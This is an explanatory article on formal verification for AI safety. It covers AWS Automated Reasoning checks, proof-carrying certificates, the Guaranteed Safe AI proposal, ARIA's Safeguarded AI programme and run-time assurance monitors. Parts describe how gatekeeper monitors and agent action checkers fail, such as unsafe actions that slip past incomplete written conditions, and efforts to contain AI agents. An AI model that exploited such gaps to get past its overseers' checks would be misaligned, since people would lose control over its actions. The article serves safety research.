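In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett translate a rule into logic, back into English and into logic again, then use a formal tool to compare the two logical versions. They tested this on Texas statutes. Disagreement shows that one of the translations went wrong, but agreement is weaker evidence that they were all correct. If the first translation turns "at least 12 months" into "more than 12 months", the later ones can repeat the mistake, and the two logical versions will still agree.

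### What "up to 99%" measures

AWS promises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses from LLMs" in *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025). Neither this announcement nor the longer launch post names a dataset. AWS repeated the figure in November in *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation* (2025). Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) published an earlier version of the technical paper that same month. The technical paper does report measurements, but of a different quantity.

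An and colleagues used ConditionalQA, a set of questions about policy documents. The answers to these questions are often correct only under certain conditions. They took 377 correct answers and made 172 wrong ones by removing a condition, reversing the answer or combining contradictory answers. They added 14 questions that the documents don't answer. The service extracted the rules from the documents automatically, and nobody corrected those rules. The researchers ran each of the 563 cases through the system three times, for a total of 1,689 decisions.

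The table compares the service with some of the alternatives they tested. LINC is an earlier system that also translates text into logic, and SelfCheckGPT looks for inconsistencies between a model's answers to the same prompt.

| Method | Correct answers approved (of 1,131) | Wrong answers approved (of 558) | "Soundness" | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, three translations must agree | 169 | 10 | 99.4% | 42.4% |
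| Amazon, one translation | 317 | 27 | 98.4% | 50.2% |
| Language model judges three times and must agree | 366 | 30 | 98.2% | 52.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 judges after extended thinking | 622 | 49 | 97.1% | 67.0% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 976 | 118 | 93.0% | 83.8% |
| LINC | 75 | 1 | 99.9% | 37.4% |

The Amazon system did not confirm 962 of the 1,131 correct answers (85%). Its 99.4% score measures what An and colleagues call soundness, which is one minus the share of all decisions that were wrong approvals. A checker that approved nothing would score 100%, while one that approved everything would score 67% on this test and 99% on answers from a chatbot that was right 99% of the time.

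The false acceptance rate is more informative. The system approved 10 of 558 wrong answers (1.8%), and about one in 18 of its approvals was a mistake. By the formula for accepted answers, if 95% of a chatbot's answers were correct, 99.4% of the approved ones would be correct. If only half of its answers were correct, that figure would fall to 89%.

An and colleagues defend the trade-off by arguing that a wrong approval does more harm than a missed one, since a person can review an unconfirmed answer or the chatbot can revise it. That is reasonable for a bank, but most correct answers would then need further work. In tests on policies from six businesses, which people had already corrected, a model rewrote its answers using the service's feedback, and three rounds raised the share with a Valid verdict from 9% to 46%. On the ConditionalQA cases, ten rounds raised it only from 10.5% to 23.6%.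 The same checker decided whether the revised answers passed, and each retry gives a wrong answer another chance to pass. Still, the checker approved an answer to only one of the 14 unanswerable questions.

The measured error rates are also uncertain. Each case ran three times, so the ten wrong approvals may come from as few as four cases. An and colleagues acknowledge that answers altered by a fixed procedure may not resemble real chatbot mistakes. Their altered dataset isn't public, and no outside group appears to have published an evaluation of the service.

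### Correcting an airline's rules

An and colleagues tested how much human review helps, using Ryanair's refund policy and 62 test cases, 44 correct and 18 wrong. With uncorrected rules, the system approved 11 of the correct cases and 2 of the wrong ones. After people spent several hours correcting the rules, it approved 20 of the correct cases and none of the wrong ones.

This is encouraging but limited evidence. Even if the 18 wrong cases were a random sample, accepting none of them would only support a false acceptance rate of at most about 15%. Only about a third of the cases were kept out of the review process, so the others may have guided the corrections. More than half of the correct cases remained unconfirmed.

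Some of the errors occurred because a rule and its exception were in distant parts of the document. One passage rules out a refund if the flight operated and the passenger didn't travel, while another grants a refund to passengers who were denied boarding. The model had written both as rules without exceptions, so they contradicted each other when a passenger was denied boarding on a flight that operated, and the verdict was Impossible.

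Other problems were in the policy itself. It offers a possible refund for a delay of at least five hours, but doesn't make clear whether passengers who travelled anyway can claim it. A better translation can't fix that, because the airline has to decide what it meant.

### Text and values the solver can't check

A Valid verdict covers only what the translation captured. AWS gives the example of a student who claims the right to submit homework late because of a fake doctor's note. If the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine, the service may return Valid. It will probably list "fake doctor's note" as untranslated, so the customer's software should check both that list and the verdict.

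AWS advises against policies that depend on free text or require the translating model to compute a value. A password rule, for example, should be checked with ordinary code, which can examine each character. If an employee gives a start date instead of a length of service, the model has to calculate the number of months, and the solver accepts whatever number the model supplies. Calculations inside the rules are safer because the solver does them, but it may run out of time on exponents or irrational numbers.

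Tables, cross-references and unstated assumptions can also be hard to translate without human help. The service works only in English, and it can't check an answer until the answer is complete. It doesn't detect off-topic answers or hidden instructions in a message. A check with three translations takes 5 to 15 seconds on average.

### Certificates for the computations around a model

The proofs in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) cover only the structured computations around the model, such as adding up scores or comparing a proposed action with a list of conditions. They don't show that the model's answer is true. Lean checks the proofs, and each certificate lists the unproved assumptions it relies on.

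Suppose a system recommends a drug and retrieves documents to support the recommendation. A language model splits the recommendation into claims, and another model scores how strongly each document supports or contradicts each claim. Ordinary code then labels every claim as supported, contradicted, contested (both supported and contradicted) or unknown. It weights the claims by importance and releases the recommendation only if enough are supported and few enough are contradicted or contested.

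Suppose a drug recommendation makes 20 equally important claims, and 19 have support but the drug's official label contradicts the other. A system that measures only support scores the recommendation 95% and may release it, while one that allows at most 2% of claims to be contradicted or contested blocks it. Lean can prove that the code applies this limit correctly, but not that the scoring model interpreted the label correctly.

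Five kinds of judgement by models or people remain unproved:

- whether a rewording keeps or changes the meaning of a text
- whether a document supports or contradicts a claim
- whether the separate claims add up to the whole answer
- whether the confidence assigned to a reasoning step is no higher than its real chance of being correct
- whether repeated samples from a model are independent

Koomullil recommends collecting test evidence for each judgement a system relies on, and repeating the tests when the model or the documents change. The published Lean code covers 22 types of certificate. A further record, meant to combine them into one report for each answer, is specified but not yet in the compiled code.

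Koomullil tried three types of certificate in four pilots. Pilot A added contradictions to HotpotQA, a public set of questions with supporting passages, and tested whether the contradiction check caught them. The check caught all of them and wrongly blocked 6.4% of acceptable answers. To catch them all, a simpler method based on text similarity had to wrongly block at least 26.6% of acceptable answers. All six of the pilot's hypotheses passed, but Koomullil had revised them over several versions of the experiment, so a test on fresh material would be more convincing.

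Pilots B and B′ concerned *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that search systems use to compare texts. A useful embedding should change more when an edit alters a text's meaning than when an edit alters only its wording. Koomullil measured both changes and found that the first was larger for 98% to 100% of long paragraphs but for only 20% to 30% of short queries, which Koomullil had designed to be difficult. The proof about the measurements is valid in both settings, but for most of the short queries it can't certify that the embedding behaves as it should.

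Pilot C tested a certificate for agents, which are models that carry out actions. The agent submits each action in a fixed format, and a small program permits the action only if it meets conditions that people have written. Pogorelec (2026), in *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*, describes a similar Amazon service, now in preview, in which a language model drafts the rules and people approve them.

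In a controlled file system, Koomullil's program blocked 67% of the unsafe actions introduced in the experiment, compared with 28% for a list of forbidden text patterns. It blocked no deletions or other destructive actions that the task called for. Its proofs need no axioms, but it fell well short of the pilot's 95% target. The remaining third of the unsafe actions met all the written conditions because those conditions were incomplete. The program's log shows which conditions to add, but only for attacks that someone has already tried.

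## A proposal for guarantees about effects in the world

Whether an AI system's action causes harm depends on what happens next, unlike whether a guest list is sorted correctly. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes bounding the chance of harm itself by adding a mathematical description of the world to the specification and the checker. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds speculative research, has put £59 million into a programme that set out to test the idea.

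### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The proposal has three parts. A *world model* describes how the AI system's actions change its surroundings. A specification defines which outcomes are acceptable in terms of that model. A verifier calculates how likely the system is to break the specification and supplies a proof that others can check. The system's output takes effect only if it passes verification.

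Suppose a learned controller decides each hour how much water to pump into a 1,000-litre tank. The specification requires the chance of an overflow within a day to be below one in 10,000. In the world model, people use anything from 0 to 200 litres an hour, and the pump jams in the "on" position with a probability of at most one in a million per hour. The verifier proves that the controller never sets the pump to add more water than the tank has room for, however much people use. The tank can then overflow only if the pump jams, which has a probability of at most 24 in a million over 24 hours, so the controller meets the specification.

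The model gives a probability for the pump but only a range for the guests. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest handling people this way because human behaviour is too complex to predict. If the proof covers everything the guests might do within the range, nobody has to estimate how likely each possibility is.

In the formal definition by Dalrymple and colleagues, the world model takes a state of the world and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what could happen next. The specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each combination of an AI system and a world model, such as the chance of an overflow. The verifier calculates or estimates that number, and the system qualifies if the result falls within a permitted range. They think society should ideally set the acceptable risk by collective deliberation.

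### The chance that the model is wrong

The proof is about the tank in the model. If someone leaves the lid off and it rains, the real tank can overflow even though the controller and the pump work perfectly.

Let H be the event that harm occurs, and M the event that the world stays within what the model allows. Harm occurs either with M or without it, so

P(H) = P(H and M) + P(H and not M) ≤ P(H and M) + P(not M).

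The verifier bounds only the first term. If it proves a bound of one in a million, but the chance that the world departs from the model is one in a thousand, the total is 0.001001. Proving a bound a thousand times tighter would reduce the total only to 0.001000001, while halving the chance of a departure would nearly halve it.

The true risk may be much lower, because many departures do no harm. If only one departure in 100 led to harm, the total would be about 11 in a million. But someone would have to justify the figure of one in 100 without using the model, because the model doesn't cover these cases.

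The chance that the world departs from the model also has to be estimated from evidence about the world. By the 3/n rule, bounding that chance at one in a million would take about three million representative trials with no departures. Even with the proof, people would still need to do testing, but they would test the model rather than the controller. One well-tested model could be used for many controllers, provided a new controller doesn't push the world into conditions that the trials didn't cover.

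Small errors also add up over time. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a specification proved for n steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a system that acts ten times a second, with ε equal to one in a million, this lower bound is 96.5% over an hour and 42% over a day. Among other things, they suggest approving a system for a limited period, after which it has to pass verification again or move to a safe mode.

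### ARIA's change of direction

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. It originally had three parts. The first would create languages and software for writing world models and checking proofs, and the second would spend £18 million on AI that could use these tools. The third would apply the results to physical systems and operations such as energy networks and clinical trials. Nine teams were working on methods for the third part by April 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

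The programme also had a political aim. Ammann recalls in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, that the programme was intended to build consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through a "gatekeeper", a system that checks outputs as described above.

In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part of the programme. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that commercial models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon have the necessary skills, so a dedicated team would be much less useful. ARIA redirected the £18 million to the tools.

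ARIA later dropped a planned second round of physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* attributes the change to the same rapid progress, which had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper offers little protection against a model that anyone can run without one. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

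By December 2026, the programme was funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. The projects aim to prove security properties of widely used software and hardware, including code on millions of Android devices. One goal is to contain AI agents. Under the current call for proposals, teams work in eight-week cycles and a separate partner attacks each verified system.

Work on physical applications has mostly been groundwork. A team working on medicine supply chains interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of its processes and identified promising uses. ARIA has not reported a physical system that operates under a proved bound on harm.

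Cybersecurity is a sensible choice for quick results because the world model can be small. It mainly has to describe the inputs a program may receive and what an attacker can do. But a proof that a program resists attack is closer to the theorems about lean-zip than to the original goal of bounding an AI system's effects on people.

### Bodies, minds and missing measurements

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that this original goal is out of reach in the near term for most of the threats that matter. One of Dickson's examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had used a formal tool to show that the lander's software would not fail because of its own bugs. Their proof did not cover the parachute, the weather or a faulty transistor. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20%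 of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50% to about 40%.

Biology is much harder to model than a landing. One possible application that Dalrymple and colleagues list is a system that checks whether a DNA sequence's risk of harmful uses is below a set bound. Dickson replies that predicting exactly what a new virus does to people would require simulating a human body, perhaps for years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes the same objection, saying that the proposal would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

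Even a perfect simulation needs accurate starting conditions. Dickson cites a project at Google that spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes (1.4 million gigabytes) of data. A model of how a particular person will react to a drug or a message would need measurements that nobody can currently make.

Other properties are hard even to state. Suppose the specification forbids a chatbot from spreading misinformation. Even a genuine photograph can mislead people when someone presents it out of context. The chatbot's developer also can't know whether a user will post an answer online, put it in a speech or email it to a friend, so it isn't clear which people the world model should include.

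Software has a similar problem. A commenter under *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* accepts that a program can come with a proof of its own behaviour, but asks how anyone could prove that it won't trigger an unknown bug in a server elsewhere on the internet. Each message it sends might be harmless by itself. A specification that ruled out the damage would have to describe weaknesses nobody has found.

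Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They define an action as harmful if it leads to an outcome worse than some default and a different action would have led to a better one. Suppose a chatbot recommends a painkiller that relieves half of someone's pain, when another would have relieved all of it. The advice did no harm if the default is no treatment, but it did if the default is the best available treatment. The definition is precise, but people still have to choose the default and predict the outcomes of both actions.

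### What the replies achieve

Dalrymple and colleagues answered some of these objections before Dickson wrote. Their main reply is that a world model can be deliberately conservative, like the range of 0 to 200 litres in the tank example. A rough model is enough if it allows for everything that could happen.

This works well when the range is easy to set and the system can do its job across all of it. But a range of human behavior wide enough to be safe may make the proof impossible. If the model allows a chatbot's users to respond to any sentence in any way, the possible responses to every sentence will include hurting someone, so the verifier will reject anything the chatbot could say.

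They also argue that an AI system must predict the world well to carry out complicated plans reliably, so if AI is dangerous enough to need these guarantees, accurate world models must be possible. This is less convincing, because an attacker only needs to predict that one plan will work, whereas a guarantee has to cover everything that could go wrong. An AI system's ability to predict the world also doesn't give people a model they can read and check.

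Supporters also point to narrower tasks. Another commenter objects that Dickson attacks an exaggerated version of the DNA proposal, since Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest machines that provably can't make *certain* pathogens. Their paper contains both versions. A machine that compares each order with a list of known pathogens doesn't need to simulate bodies, and proving that it refuses everything on the list is realistic. But this proof doesn't cover a new virus, which is the case that worries people most about powerful AI.

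Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the proposal, replies to Dickson that engineers should design systems to be verifiable instead of trying to verify existing ones. Omohundro's priority is infrastructure that AI can't break into. A programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, provides good evidence that this can work. It put verified components, such as the seL4 operating-system core, into real vehicles, including a helicopter that carried people. According to Ammann, the components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers. The main obstacle to doing this more widely was the cost of writing the proofs, and AI is rapidly reducing that cost.

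The guarantees need not be absolute either. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark asks for at least a quantitative limit on risk, as regulators do for medicines. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better engineering theory later helped reduce the rate to below 0.4% per decade. Engineering calculations are extremely useful even though no proof covers everything that could happen to a bridge.

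Dickson mostly accepts this, and says that claims about rough estimates of failure rates would be much more reasonable. The two sides still disagree about what to call the result and how far to rely on it. Bridge builders could improve their models by studying thousands of bridges, including ones that fell. Nobody has a comparable record for AI systems more capable than people, and some of their failures might be too serious to learn from.

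### A backup controller that can brake

*Run-time assurance* is an older engineering method for making an unverified controller safe. A monitor tracks the controller, and a simple backup takes over before the system leaves a region known to be safe. The proof then has to cover only the monitor and the backup, however complicated the main controller is.

Suppose a neural network drives a van at 10 metres per second. The van can brake at 5 metres per second squared or more and accelerate at no more than 3, and the monitor checks the van every tenth of a second. In the worst case, the network accelerates until the next check, which takes the van about 1.0 metre further and raises its speed to 10.3 metres per second. Stopping from that speed takes another 10.3²/(2 × 5) = 10.6 metres. So if the nearest obstacle is more than 11.6 metres away, the monitor can safely leave the network in control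 for another tenth of a second. Otherwise, it applies the brakes.

The monitor repeats this calculation at every check, using the current speed. It leaves the network in control only if the van will still have room to stop at the next check. By induction, the van never hits a stationary obstacle, whatever the network outputs.

This guarantee still depends on a world model, but a very small one, consisting of the limits on braking and acceleration, an accurate distance sensor and an obstacle that doesn't move. On ice, where braking might reach only 1 metre per second squared, stopping from 10 metres per second would take 50 metres and the guarantee would fail.

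One example is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the US Air Force began using on F-16 fighters in 2014. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot hasn't reacted, perhaps because a hard turn has made them lose consciousness, the system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls it up and returns control. The Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots. The main controller is a person rather than a neural network, but the method is the same, because the system only needs to know where the aircraft is heading. The rescues show that the method works in practice, but not how often it would fail. The system also can't protect a pilot from an obstacle missing from the map, which is part of its world model.

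Dalrymple and colleagues include monitors and backups in their own proposal for self-driving cars. Their monitor would also look for signs that the world model is wrong, such as weather it doesn't cover, and the backup would rely on weaker assumptions. This could reduce the larger term in the bound. If the monitor caught 99% of departures in time and the backup handled all of those safely, the chance of an uncontrolled departure would fall from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000.

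### Why advice is different

Braking suits this method because sensors can measure speed and distance while there is still time to act, a short formula describes the safe region, and stopping keeps the van inside that region.

Advice has none of these advantages. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether to stop taking a medicine. Any harm depends on the person's health and on what they decide to do, and it may happen weeks later, where the chatbot has no sensors. By then, nobody can take the answer back. A monitor would have to judge the text before the person sees it, but nobody has been able to write the specification of harmful advice that this requires.

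Refusing to answer, which seems equivalent to braking, isn't always safe. A person with chest pain who gets no answer may wait at home instead of calling an ambulance. Always replying "call a doctor" would be safer in that case, but a monitor still couldn't prove that the person will call one, or determine which other questions need the same reply.

The method becomes useful again if the advice has to pass through a machine. If a language model recommends insulin doses to a pump, a small verified program can refuse any dose above the limit a doctor has set for the patient, whatever the model recommends. A dose below the limit may still be wrong, and the program can't protect a patient who reads the recommendation and injects the insulin by hand.
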